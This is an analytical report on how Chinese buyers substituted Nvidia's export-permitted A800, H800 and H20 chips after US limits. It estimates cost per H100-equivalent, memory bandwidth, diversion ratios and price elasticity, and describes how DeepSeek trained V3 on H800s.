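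The A800 and H800 did not suffer this kind of loss. In the January table, an A800 costs the same $12,000 as an A100, and its price per H100e is higher because it is an older generation of chip. The H800 looks 20% more expensive than the H100, but that gap may come from the reference price. When Epoch AI estimated prices by year, its model used the same range for both chips, and it put the H100's 2023 price at $27,000 to $35,000. Within that range, an H800 could easily have cost no more than an H100.

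### Recomputing with later data

A later Epoch AI analysis covers sales to the end of 2025 and compares chips by performance per dollar. Unlike the earlier analysis, it converts spending into constant 2025 dollars, and it replaces the flat $25,000 price for the H100 with $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

H20 spending comes to $18.5 billion in 2025 dollars, up from $17.9 billion because of inflation. The analysis puts the H20's performance per dollar at 0.31 to 0.32 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price. Multiplying each quarter's H20 spending by that quarter's rating and dividing by $26,000 gives 224,000 H100e, the same total as in January. The analysis groups the A800 and H800 with Google's chips and others, but the group's spending in the third quarter of 2023, $2.93 billion, matches the January figures for the A800, the H800 and Google's chips after about 6% inflation.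 So the estimated volumes had not changed.

Using each year's H100 price instead of a flat $25,000 slightly narrows the gap in cost per H100-equivalent (H100e). At the 2024 price of $28,000, the H20 cost 2.9 times as much per H100e as the H100, compared with 3.2 times at $25,000. At the 2023 price of $30,000, the H800 and the H100 cost the same per H100e.

These counts may still change. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page records another update to the sales database on 24 November 2026.

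### Counting memory bandwidth

The same method works for any quantity that can be added up across chips. Epoch AI estimates the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped worldwide by multiplying the number of each chip by the rate at which that chip reads its memory, then adding the results. If a chip comes in several versions, Epoch AI uses the most popular one, or an average if no version clearly dominated sales.

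Applying this to the permitted chips requires an assumption about how many H800s were cards rather than modules. The figures below assume that all were modules, with the same memory bandwidth as the H100 module, 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). They use 1.95 TB/s for the A800, the middle of its range, and 4.0 TB/s for the H20.

| Chip | Price per H100e | Price per TB/s of memory bandwidth | Price per 100 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth |
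|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,000 | $7,500 | $2,800 |
| H800 | $30,000 | $9,000 | $7,500 |
| A800 | $38,100 | $6,200 | $3,000 |
| H20 | $80,200 | $3,000 | $1,300 |

When the chips are ranked by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the H20 moves from last place to first, and the A800 moves ahead of the H100 and H800. The H100 and H800 keep their order relative to each other because they are nearly the same chip sold at different prices. The last column shows what the 2022 limit cost buyers, who paid 2.7 times as much for the same NVLink bandwidth with H800s as with H100s.

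The same two quarters look very different by this count.

| | Q3 2023 (A800 and H800) | Q4 2024 (H20) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ($bn) | 2.0 | 3.9 | +91% |
| Chips | 85,200 | 325,400 | 3.8 times |
| Peak arithmetic (H100e) | 65,700 | 48,700 | −26% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 246,000 | 1,302,000 | 5.3 times |
| Rated power of the chips (megawatts) | 51 | 130 | 2.5 times |

In total, the A800 and H800 supplied about 626,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the H20 supplied about 6 million. Excluding H20s that went outside China, the H20 still supplied nine times as much as the other two combined. The H20s would make up about 8.5% of the 70 million TB/s that Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips shipped worldwide since 2022. They account for about 1.5% of the world's peak arithmetic performance, based on Epoch's January count of 15 million H100 equivalents.

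An H20's rated maximum power is 400 watts and an H100's is 700, but H20s draw nearly four times as much power as H100s to supply the same amount of computing. They draw about half as much for the same memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, an AI data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so an operator who trained models on H20s would also have had to build a much larger site than with H100s.

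### How much depends on the assumed prices and on peak speeds

The H20's place in the ranking is fairly safe against errors in the prices. At $10,000, the lowest price in Epoch AI's range, the H20 cost about $67,000 per H100e, more than twice the $32,000 an H100 cost at the top of its 2024 range. By memory bandwidth, the H20 at its highest price of $15,000 cost $3,750 per TB/s, while the A800 at its lowest price of $10,000 cost about $5,100. The order of the other three chips is less certain because their price ranges overlap. Epoch AI warns, though, that prices are especially uncertain for chips sold into restricted markets.

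The 26% fall in quarterly arithmetic capacity is less certain. The 5th to 95th percentile ranges, added up across chips, overlap, at 52,600 to 82,000 H100e for the 2023 quarter and 37,600 to 63,500 for the 2024 quarter. Matching the 2023 quarter would have taken about 440,000 H20s, which at the same revenue implies a price near $9,000 each, below every report that Epoch relies on. An error in the H800's rating would matter more. If all the H800s were cards rather than modules, each would count as 0.76 H100e, the 2023 quarter would drop to 52,400 H100e, and the fall would be only 7%. Eight-chip H800 servers reportedly cost about as much as an eight-module H100 server, which suggests that many H800s were modules, but nobody has published the split.

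Computing power did not come close to keeping pace with spending. Even if the H800s were cards, buyers in late 2024 spent 91% more than in the earlier quarter for slightly less computing power.

Comparing chip prices alone makes the H20 look better for arithmetic than it was, because it leaves out the rest of the server. SemiAnalysis's estimate for an eight-chip H100 server leaves about $75,000 for parts other than the GPUs. If an H20 server needed the same parts, it would cost $171,000 and supply 1.2 H100e, or about $143,000 per H100e. The H100 server would cost $275,000, or about $34,000 per H100e. Including these parts raises the H20's cost per H100e from 3.2 times the H100's to 4.2 times, and reduces its advantage in memory bandwidth per dollar from 2.5 times to 1.9 times.

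Peak speed is a larger problem, since no real workload runs a chip at its limit all the time. Epoch AI lists software, model design, workload shape, server layout, the network and the two kinds of bandwidth among the reasons real performance differs from the specification sheet. These factors could favour the H20. It has far more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic, so its arithmetic units probably spend less time waiting for data and reach a higher share of their peak.

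A dollar spent on H20s buys 31% as much peak arithmetic as a dollar spent on H100s. An H20 would therefore have to run at 100% of its peak to match the cost of an H100 running at 31%. At the H100's later price of $28,000, the break-even point is 35%. Training jobs that used more than about a third of an H100's peak were therefore cheaper on the H100, however efficiently the H20 ran.

Comparing the two chips at 8 bits rather than 16 makes little difference, because the ratio between them is the same. The Institute for Progress notes that Nvidia's chips of this generation do not calculate natively in 4-bit numbers, so neither chip can gain from newer formats.

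### What "best permitted hardware" means

The 2022 rule left one chip ahead in nearly every respect, so the best chip still on sale was fairly easy to identify. The H800 matched or beat the A800 on every quality of the chip itself, though the A800 was cheaper per TB/s and many buyers wanted it. After October 2023, the best chip Nvidia could sell in China was the H20, which was better than its predecessor on some qualities and much worse on others.

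The best measure of a chip depends on whether it is used for training or inference. The Institute for Progress considers 8-bit arithmetic performance most relevant to training, because the arithmetic units usually limit a training run, and memory bandwidth most relevant to inference. This works in most cases, but both choices need qualifying.

Training depends mainly on total arithmetic per dollar, then on interconnect bandwidth. The H20 has strong interconnect, but a company needs about 67,000 of them to match the arithmetic of 10,000 H100s, and has to coordinate them all. The A800 and H800 had full arithmetic performance but slower links.

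For inference, the answer depends on how many users share each chip. On the same model with 70 billion weights, one H20 produces at most about 2,100 tokens a second. The price of one H100 buys 2.1 H20s, which together produce up to about 4,400. An H100 exceeds that only when it handles more than about 92 replies at once. Below that number, H20s produce more text per dollar.

Memory capacity pushes the crossover further in the H20's favour, because a chip also has to store working data for every conversation. With this model loaded, an H20 has 26 GB free and an H100 has 10 GB. An operator can avoid this limit by spreading the model over several chips, so 92 is only a rough guide.

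Memory bandwidth alone is an imperfect measure of inference too, since it would rate the H20 above the H100 even for an operator with hundreds of users per chip. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. A single index is still based on an assumed typical workload, and the workloads of Chinese buyers in 2024 may have been different.

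Comparing the H20 with Chinese-made chips shows how much the answer on substitution depends on whether one measures spending or computing power. In the January data from Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $42,000 per H100e in late 2024, roughly half the H20's price. Huawei's newer 910C cost about $26,000 per H100e. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Huawei supplied about 45,000 H100e for $1.75 billion, while Nvidia supplied 48,700 H100e in H20s for $3.9 billion. The Huawei quantities are rough, and Epoch cautions against taking its ranges literally.

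Buyers who wanted only peak arithmetic speed would have bought every Ascend chip they could get before paying $80,000 per H100e for H20s. Yet they spent more than twice as much on H20s as on Ascend chips. They may have valued the H20's memory bandwidth and Nvidia's software, which the Institute for Progress describes as much more reliable than Huawei's. Or Huawei may have sold everything it could make, leaving the H20 as the only chip available in quantity. The first explanation would make the H20 a good substitute for at least some of what the H100 did, but under the second, its sales would be better evidence of a shortage than of how well it served buyers.

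## How readily did buyers move to the best chip still on sale?

Chinese buyers moved quickly and spent heavily, but they did not replace everything they had lost. After the 2022 limit, purchases of the A800 and H800 replaced most, and possibly all, of the spending that the limit would otherwise have stopped. After the 2023 limit, Chinese companies spent roughly 60 cents on H20s (plausibly 40 to 70 cents) for every dollar they would probably have spent on unrestricted Nvidia chips. The H20s replaced only about a fifth of the lost computing power.

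Each of these figures compares what buyers bought with what they would have bought without a limit. Estimates of actual purchases are accurate to within about a third. Most of the uncertainty comes from assumptions about what buyers would have bought without a limit, which nobody could observe.

### Two measures of substitution

Economists who review mergers want to know where a product's customers would go if it disappeared. They measure this with the diversion ratio:

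Diversion ratio = extra purchases of the alternative ÷ lost purchases of the banned product

If a ban prevents $100 of A100 purchases and buyers spend $60 more on A800s because of it, the ratio of extra to lost purchases is 0.6. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 only because of the export limits, so all their sales count as extra purchases. The lost purchases are an estimate of what Chinese buyers would have bought without the limits.

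The ratio measures how willing buyers were to keep buying from Nvidia if it is calculated in dollars, and how much computing power they still bought despite the ban if it is calculated in H100 equivalents (H100e). The dollar ratio can exceed 1, because a company that needs a fixed amount of computation has to spend more if each chip does less. The A800 was as fast as the A100 and cost about the same, so a ratio well above 1 for the A800 would mean that the estimate of what buyers would have bought without the ban is too low.

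The elasticity of substitution measures how buyers divide their purchases between two goods as prices change:

Elasticity of substitution = −(% change in the quantity of A relative to B) ÷ (% change in the price of A relative to B)

With an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in the price of H20s relative to Huawei's chips would reduce relative purchases of H20s by 2%. Estimating the elasticity takes many price changes while both goods are on sale. An export ban cuts legal purchases of the banned chip to zero whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 5, so the fall can't be used to estimate the elasticity. There were also only two switches, and demand, supply and the chips themselves all changed between them.

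### From the A100 to the A800 and H800

In August 2022 Nvidia estimated that the new licence requirement might block up to about $400 million of sales to China that quarter, which is the best available measure of the sales at stake. After the quarter ended on 30 October, Nvidia told analysts that sales of alternative products in China had largely offset the revenue lost to the restrictions. "Largely" presumably means more than half, which puts the diversion ratio for those first two months between 0.5 and 1. Nvidia did not name the alternative products, but they may have included A800s, which were already in production, and older chips that the rule did not cover.

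Chinese buyers switched when the market was weak. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022) gives data-centre revenue of $3.83 billion for the quarter, only 1% more than in the quarter before, and Jon Peddie Research attributes the slow growth partly to weakness in China. The switch came before the rush for AI chips that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it is the only evidence of substitution from a period without a boom.

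Spending then recovered within about two quarters. Epoch AI estimates that A800 sales were $0.34 billion in the last quarter of 2022, or 84% of the $400 million at risk, and that combined A800 and H800 sales were $0.57 billion in the first quarter of 2023. Computing power recovered just as fast. At $12,000 each, $400 million would have bought A100s with about 10,500 H100e of computing power, and Chinese buyers got about 8,900 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 16,600 in the first quarter of 2023. These quarterly figures depend on Epoch's assumption about China's share of Nvidia's sales, so the exact timing is uncertain.

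### From the H800 to the H20

The second switch was slower, partly because the ban took effect sooner than scheduled and the H20 was delayed. The October 2023 rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had told it the rule applied immediately. Nvidia had planned to launch the H20 in November, which would have left a gap of only a few weeks. According to Asia Financial, the launch slipped because server makers had trouble integrating the chip, and the first production runs were small and went mainly to major customers.

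Epoch AI dates the first H20 shipments to February 2024. Reuters's sources said the chip became widely available in China only in April, according to DT Next's *Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say*. The gap was between three and six months, depending on whether it ends with the first deliveries or general availability.

| | A100 to A800 and H800 | H800 to H20 |
|---|---|---|
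| Nvidia had to stop selling the old chip | Late August 2022 | Late October 2023 |
| Replacement available | October or November 2022 | February 2024 for some customers, April for most |
| Spending back at its earlier level | First quarter of 2023 | Probably mid-2024 |
| Peak arithmetic back at its earlier level | First quarter of 2023 | Never; the best H20 quarter was 18% below the third quarter of 2023 |

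Epoch's estimates probably overstate how quickly spending recovered after the second switch. They imply that Nvidia sold about 200,000 H20s, worth $2.4 billion, in its fiscal quarter to 28 April 2024, which is more than the $2.2 billion Chinese buyers spent on A800s and H800s in the quarter before the ban. But Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in May 2024 that data-centre revenue in China was "down significantly" from its level before the October rule. Her statement is better evidence than Epoch's model, which assigns the H20 the same share of revenue in every quarter.

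If Epoch's total for the year is right, sales in the later quarters must have been higher than Epoch estimates. That would make Claus Aasholm's claim of 50% growth every quarter more plausible, because the growth starts from a lower level. Quarterly sales of $1.6 billion, $2.4 billion, $3.6 billion and $5.4 billion add up to roughly the $12.9 billion that Epoch's assumptions imply for fiscal 2025. On that path, spending was 28% below its earlier level in the first quarter and passed it in the second, from May to July 2024. Other paths, including some with slower growth, would also fit the total.

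### Why large buyers hesitated

Early in 2024, it looked as if Chinese companies might not switch to the H20 at all. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had been testing samples since November and had told Nvidia that they would order far fewer chips in 2024 than they had planned. TrendForce's *Cooling Response to NVIDIA’s Exclusive Chips for China* (2024) summarises their reasons:

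- Testers found that the H20 moved data between processors efficiently, which made it better than Chinese chips for building clusters. But they needed more H20s to match Nvidia's earlier chips, and that raised costs.
- Each downgrade by Nvidia narrowed its lead over Chinese chips, so Alibaba and Tencent moved some orders to domestic suppliers.
- The US government had promised to review its limits regularly, so a company that built its systems around the H20 could lose its supply.

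Silicon UK's *Nvidia Finds Reduced China Demand For Slower Chips* reports that cloud companies had to make expensive changes to their technology each time Nvidia changed the chips it sold in China. A buyer that expected another ban therefore had reason to compare the H20 with a Huawei chip over several years, even if the H20 was the better chip at the time.

Three supply-chain sources told Reuters that the H20 was abundant in China by May 2024, and two of them said it sold in some cases for over 10% less than Huawei's Ascend 910B. Distributors were asking about 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) for an H20 and more than 120,000 yuan for a 910B. An eight-card H20 server cost 1.1 million to 1.3 million yuan, while one with 910Bs started at 1.3 million to 1.5 million yuan. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said the H20 cost more to make than the H100 because of its larger memory, yet sold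 for half the price.

These prices are the closest the record comes to a test of price elasticity, but they cover both chips at only one date. Calculating an elasticity would take a second pair of prices and the quantities sold at each. Other things besides Nvidia's price were changing in those months. Beijing had instructed companies to buy Chinese chips, and two of the sources said those instructions had eased in recent months.

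Government buyers favoured Huawei more clearly. Reuters checked incomplete procurement records and found that five state or state-affiliated buyers had shown interest in H20s over six months, while more than a dozen had shown interest in Huawei's 910Bs. Private companies, which made up most of the market, were starting to buy H20s. Alibaba had ordered more than 30,000, worth about $360 million at $12,000 each. That was well short of what Chinese internet companies had been committing to Nvidia the year before.

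Fortune (2024) reported in June that Chinese AI companies were rationing their services because they did not have enough chips, which seems to contradict the surplus. Both reports can be true if companies were short of computing power but did not think the H20 was a good way to get it, or if the chips had not yet reached their data centres. The H20 had been widely available for only about two months, so this delay explains at least part of the shortage.

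The hesitation did not last. Epoch estimates that buyers purchased about 600,000 H20s in the second half of 2024, and the high end of its range is about 780,000. Purchases were large, but probably smaller than the nearly one million Patel had forecast.

### Estimating what buyers would have spent

The simplest counterfactual assumes that Chinese spending would have grown as fast as spending elsewhere. The calculation below covers Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025 and was the H20's only full year on sale.

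1. In the fiscal quarter to 29 October 2023, Nvidia's chip revenue was about $11.5 billion. Chinese buyers accounted for $2.2 billion, or 19%, and buyers elsewhere for $9.35 billion.
2. In fiscal 2025, Nvidia's chip revenue was $99.2 billion, which is its compute revenue of $102.3 billion less 3% for software and cloud services. The H20 took about 13% of that, or $12.9 billion, and other chips $86.3 billion.
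3. Buyers outside China had been spending at an annual rate of $37.4 billion before the ban (four times $9.35 billion). Their spending therefore grew by a factor of 2.31.
4. Chinese buyers had been spending at an annual rate of $8.8 billion. With the same growth, they would have spent $20.3 billion in fiscal 2025.
5. The diversion ratio in dollars is $12.9 billion ÷ $20.3 billion, or 0.64.
6. In 2024 the H20 cost about 2.9 times as much per H100e as the H100. Dividing 0.64 by 2.9 gives a diversion ratio of 0.22 in H100e.

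Another common counterfactual is that China would have kept its 19% share of Nvidia's revenue. Applied to the $99.2 billion Nvidia actually earned, this gives $18.9 billion and a ratio of 0.68. But higher Chinese spending would also have raised Nvidia's total revenue, and 19% of that larger total is $20.3 billion, the same as under equal growth. The two assumptions are therefore equivalent, and their results differ only when the total is left uncorrected.

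The table shows how the ratio changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Counterfactual spending ($bn) | H20 spending ($bn) | Diversion ratio, dollars | Diversion ratio, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays at its rate in August to October 2023 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 0.51 |
| China keeps 19% of Nvidia's actual revenue | 18.9 | 12.9 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Spending grows as fast as elsewhere | 20.3 | 12.9 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
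| The same, with the H20 at 11.5% of revenue | 20.6 | 11.4 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| The same, with China's earlier share at 25% | 28.8 | 12.9 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The first row is the comparison people make when they say that Nvidia's Chinese business recovered. It is the least credible row, because it assumes that Chinese companies would have ignored an AI boom that more than doubled spending elsewhere. The 11.5% row allows for the possibility that Epoch's 13% includes too much of Nvidia's gaming revenue. The last row uses the top of the range for China's share of data-centre revenue in Qian (2023), *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*. That figure is probably too high, since Fortune (2023) reported that China and the other destinations under the limits together made up about a quarter. Combining the two corrections gives the lowest ratio, 0.39 in dollars and 0.13 in H100e.

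Epoch's chip counts give a similar answer for calendar 2024. Buyers outside China spent about $7.15 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in the third quarter of 2023 and $74.2 billion in all of 2024, 2.6 times the annualized third-quarter rate. If Chinese spending had grown as fast, it would have reached $21.2 billion. Chinese buyers spent $11.6 billion on H20s, so the ratio of actual to counterfactual spending is 0.54. Measured in H100e, the same method gives a counterfactual of 755,000 and actual purchases of 144,000, a ratio of 0.19. The 2024 figures include the first sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which Chinese buyers would presumably also have wanted.

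Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter to 27 April 2025, which can replace Epoch's estimate. The same method gives a counterfactual of about $7.0 billion and a ratio of 0.66. The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that H20 exports needed a licence, which cut sales short, so a full quarter of sales would have given a higher ratio.

Nvidia's revenue shows a very different result when sorted by the location of customers' headquarters instead of by billing address, as in the earlier figures. By this measure, reported in *Segment Information* in Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026, customers based in China, including Hong Kong, spent $12.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025. Their share of Nvidia's revenue fell only from 20% to 19%. Revenue from all other customers grew 2.17 times. If Chinese customers' spending had grown as fast, it would have reached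 $26.8 billion, so the ratio of actual spending to that amount is 0.94.

That figure is best treated as a ceiling. Like the billing figures, it includes gaming cards and machines that Chinese server makers sell abroad. Its base year also includes three months when Nvidia had almost nothing to sell to Chinese data centres, which makes the recovery look stronger. But the headquarters figure for fiscal 2025 is $7.9 billion higher than the billing figure, and some of that difference may be H20s that Nvidia invoiced elsewhere. If so, the true dollar ratio is above 0.64.

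The same method works less well for the first switch, because nobody published China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before August 2022. China's 26% share of total revenue in fiscal 2022 is a rough stand-in. If its data-centre share was the same, the fall to 19% gives a ratio of 0.67. Alternatively, if Chinese spending had grown from the $400 million at risk in one quarter of 2022 at the rate seen elsewhere, it would have reached $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2023. Chinese buyers spent $2.0 billion that quarter, a ratio of about 1.7, which suggests that $400 million was a low base from a weak quarter. In H100e, the ratios are the same or up to 13% lower, depending on whether the H800 cost more than the H100.

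### What the ratios imply about price

Although the record gives no elasticity of substitution, it does allow a rough price elasticity of demand, which measures how much less of something people buy when its price goes up. After the 2023 limit, the lowest price at which Nvidia could legally sell peak arithmetic to China rose about 2.9 times. If purchases fell to 0.22 of the counterfactual, the elasticity is:

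ln(0.22) ÷ ln(2.9) = −1.4

A 1% increase in price would then reduce the quantity bought by about 1.4%. The ratios in the table, excluding the first row but including the case that combines the two corrections, give elasticities from −1.3 to −1.9. At an elasticity of −1, buyers would have spent the same amount of money and accepted less computing power.

The estimate of −1.4 assumes that buyers wanted the H20 only for arithmetic. Buyers who wanted memory bandwidth for running models paid less per unit of bandwidth for H20s than for H100s, so they faced no price increase. Because H20 buyers included both those who wanted arithmetic and those who wanted bandwidth, the estimate describes the market as a whole in 2024 and would not predict the behaviour of a company that only trained models. It also leaves out Huawei's chips, which offered cheaper arithmetic to anyone who could get them.

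### Where the rest of the spending went

A diversion ratio of 0.6 leaves 40% of the lost spending unexplained. Some of it went to Huawei. Epoch's estimates for 2024 are 400,000 Ascend 910Bs and 50,000 of the newer 910Cs, together worth about $7.0 billion, or 33% of the $21.2 billion counterfactual. An earlier Epoch article put 2024 production of the 910B at only 200,000, which would be worth $3 billion, or 14%. Both figures overstate diversion, because Beijing's instruction to buy Chinese chips would have led to some Huawei orders even without an export limit. Using the higher figure, Nvidia's H20s and Huawei's chips together account for at most 87% of the lost spending.

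Smuggling matters more when measured by computing power than it does in the accounts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The A800, H800 and H20 together supplied about 380,000 H100e. At the median estimate, Chinese buyers got more peak computing power from smuggled chips than from all three permitted ones, though at the low end they got less. The documented cases alone come to nearly 300,000 H100e, which supports at least the low end.

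The H20's ratio of about 0.2, measured in H100 equivalents, understates how much of the lost computing power China recovered, because it counts only what buyers got from the best chip Nvidia could legally sell them.

### Would buyers have bought so many chips anyway?

Several other developments affected Chinese purchases at the same time as the limits. The table shows whether each one makes the estimated diversion ratio too high or too low.

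| Factor | A800 and H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand boom after ChatGPT | Too high, if the baseline is 2022 | Little effect, if China's demand grew as fast as elsewhere |
| Worldwide chip shortage in 2023 | Too high | Too high |
| Stockpiling before the 2023 rule | Too high | Too low |
| Stockpiling in early 2025 | No effect | Slightly too high |
| H20's late launch | No effect | Too low |
| Beijing's instruction to buy Chinese chips | Little effect | Too low |
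| Smuggled chips | Probably too low | Too low |
| Nvidia's price cuts | No effect | Too high |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023 to $14.5 billion in the quarter to October. Qian reported that Chinese companies launched dozens of large language models in 2023 and trained most of them on Nvidia chips. The AI boom explains the growth in Chinese spending, but not why China's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales held up at around a fifth. That required Chinese buyers to accept the A800 and H800 about as readily as others accepted the A100 and H100. Comparing China with the rest of the world therefore removes most of the boom's effect, if Chinese demand would otherwise have grown at the same pace. If Chinese companies had fewer profitable uses for AI in 2024 than American ones, the counterfactual is too high and the true ratio for the H20 is above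 0.64.

Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand in 2023. It told investors in November that growth elsewhere would more than offset falling sales to China and other restricted destinations. Buyers who face a long wait for any chip will take whatever is available, so the A800 and H800 probably sold better than they would have in an ordinary market. The shortage also affects the baseline for judging H20 sales. If Nvidia rationed its Chinese customers in 2023, the $2.2 billion they spent in the last quarter before the ban was less than they wanted to spend, and the estimate of what they would have spent in 2024 without the ban is too low. By May 2024 the H20 was plentiful, so its later sales are better evidence of what buyers chose.

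In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) breaks this down into $1 billion for about 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year and $4 billion for chips to be delivered in 2024. Experts told Yicai, a Chinese business news service, that the buyers feared tougher limits and believed new rules generally did not affect confirmed orders. Nvidia responded that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often order many months ahead.

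Both explanations are probably partly right, but the buyers were wrong about confirmed orders. The October rule put more than $5 billion of orders for 2024 at risk, according to *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). Nvidia had already completed its 2023 deliveries and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders early when the rule took effect.

Epoch's model estimates A800 sales to all Chinese buyers in 2023 at 93,000, with a range of 71,000 to 121,000. If the four companies received the 100,000 A800s they ordered, the 93,000 estimate is too low, though 100,000 is within the range.

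H20 sales in 2024 provided less computing power than the cancelled orders would have. The $5 billion in cancelled orders would have bought about 167,000 H800s at $30,000 each, equivalent to 167,000 H100s (H100e). All the H20s sold to Chinese buyers that year came to 144,000 H100e.

Stockpiling could have inflated the baseline for the H20 estimate. If a quarter of Chinese purchases in August to October 2023 were for stock, the counterfactual for fiscal 2025 falls from $20.3 billion to $15.2 billion and the ratio rises to 0.85. The effect was probably smaller, because China's share of data-centre revenue was already about a fifth or more before the summer and Nvidia had few spare chips to fill extra orders quickly. Companies that stockpiled H800s also needed fewer H20s in early 2024, which lowers the measured ratio further.

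Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban, two people with direct knowledge told The Information. At $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, more than Chinese buyers had received in all of 2024. Nvidia delivered $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to 27 April, or 29% of the reported orders.

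Buyers also had motives other than fear of a ban. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia gets a boost from China’s DeepSeek ahead of earnings*, relayed a Reuters report whose sources attributed the surge mainly to demand for the low-cost models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Smaller companies in healthcare and education had also adopted servers that ran these models. Nvidia's accounts don't separate panic orders from orders placed to serve new users, and the US government imposed a licence requirement in April, before anyone could see how many of the chips buyers would have used. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, so it had been preparing to fill a good part of these orders.

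Sales from this period barely affect the main estimate, because fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January, less than four weeks into the calendar quarter. They do affect the ratio of 0.66 for the quarter to April 2025, which stockpiling raised and the early end of sales lowered.

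## What did buyers do with the weaker chips?

Chinese companies trained at least one leading model on H800s, and seem to have used most H20s to run finished models. The evidence that anyone trained a large model on H20s is weak. Purchase figures can't settle how buyers used the chips, because Nvidia's accounts record a sale the same way whether the chip is running or in storage.

### DeepSeek-V3, trained on H800s

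DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. This design divides much of the network into sub-networks (experts) and sends each token, or fragment of text, to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

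According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about 57 days of continuous use of the whole cluster. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final adjustments to its behaviour took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost $5.576 million.

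DeepSeek's cluster contained under 2% of the 116,400 H800s that Epoch AI estimates Chinese buyers got. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, identifies the chips as the module version, which matches an H100 on 8-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek's difficulty was moving data. Nvidia had cut the module's NVLink rate from 900 to 400 GB/s, and a mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of traffic, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to travel to its experts and back. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. The engineers took four main steps:

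- **More network capacity.** They gave each server of eight H800s eight fast adapters for InfiniBand, the network that connects servers to each other.
- **Shorter journeys.** They spread the 256 experts over groups of eight servers and let each token visit at most four of them. A token crosses the slower network once per server, and NVLink then distributes it inside. This halves the traffic between servers in the worst case.
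- **Overlapping work.** Their scheduling algorithm, DualPipe, moves data for one part of the job while the chip calculates another, so chips seldom wait.
- **No tensor parallelism.** This common technique splits single matrix multiplications across chips and depends on a fast NVLink.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit. That step would have worked on an H100 too and was unrelated to the slower link.

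The workarounds used up part of each chip. Zhao and colleagues report that up to 20 of each H800's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its cores, handled communication during training. An H100 module has 132 of them. If an H800 module has the same number, up to about 15% of them were unavailable for the model's calculations, though H100s would also have had to do some of this communication work.

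At about 250 billion operations per token, DeepSeek's pre-training took roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 386 trillion operations per second per chip, or 20% of the H800's 8-bit peak. At Epoch's reference prices, an H20 would have to reach about 52% of its own peak to do the same training for the same spending on chips. That may be possible, given the H20's faster memory and NVLink. To finish in the same time, DeepSeek would have needed about 5,100 H20s running at 52% of peak, or about 13,700 running at 20%.

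DeepSeek also used H800s to run V3 and its reasoning model R1 for users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about running the same models on Huawei hardware, describes a system in which groups of 144 H800s generate replies together. Each chip produces an average of 1,850 tokens a second across all its users.

Zhao and colleagues calculate theoretical ceilings for a single user of 67 tokens a second when InfiniBand connects the chips and about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system that joins 72 chips by NVLink. The lower ceiling depends on the network between servers, so H100s on the same network would face it too. The comparison shows how far DeepSeek was behind the Blackwell generation, but it is little help in judging the harm done by the H800's slower link.

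### Did Tencent train Hunyuan-Large on H20s?

The best-known claim that a Chinese company trained a leading model on H20s comes from *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024). The Berkeley researchers studied Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion weights that Tencent released in November 2024. They write that the project's README, the introductory file published with the code, explicitly states that Tencent trained the model on H20s.

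They also tested how much the code alone could reveal about the chips:

1. The training scripts use Nvidia's own library for communication between chips, which rules out AMD.
2. They use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which Nvidia's GPUs have supported only since the A100's generation.
3. They let chips in different servers exchange data directly, a feature that Nvidia restricts to its data-centre products.

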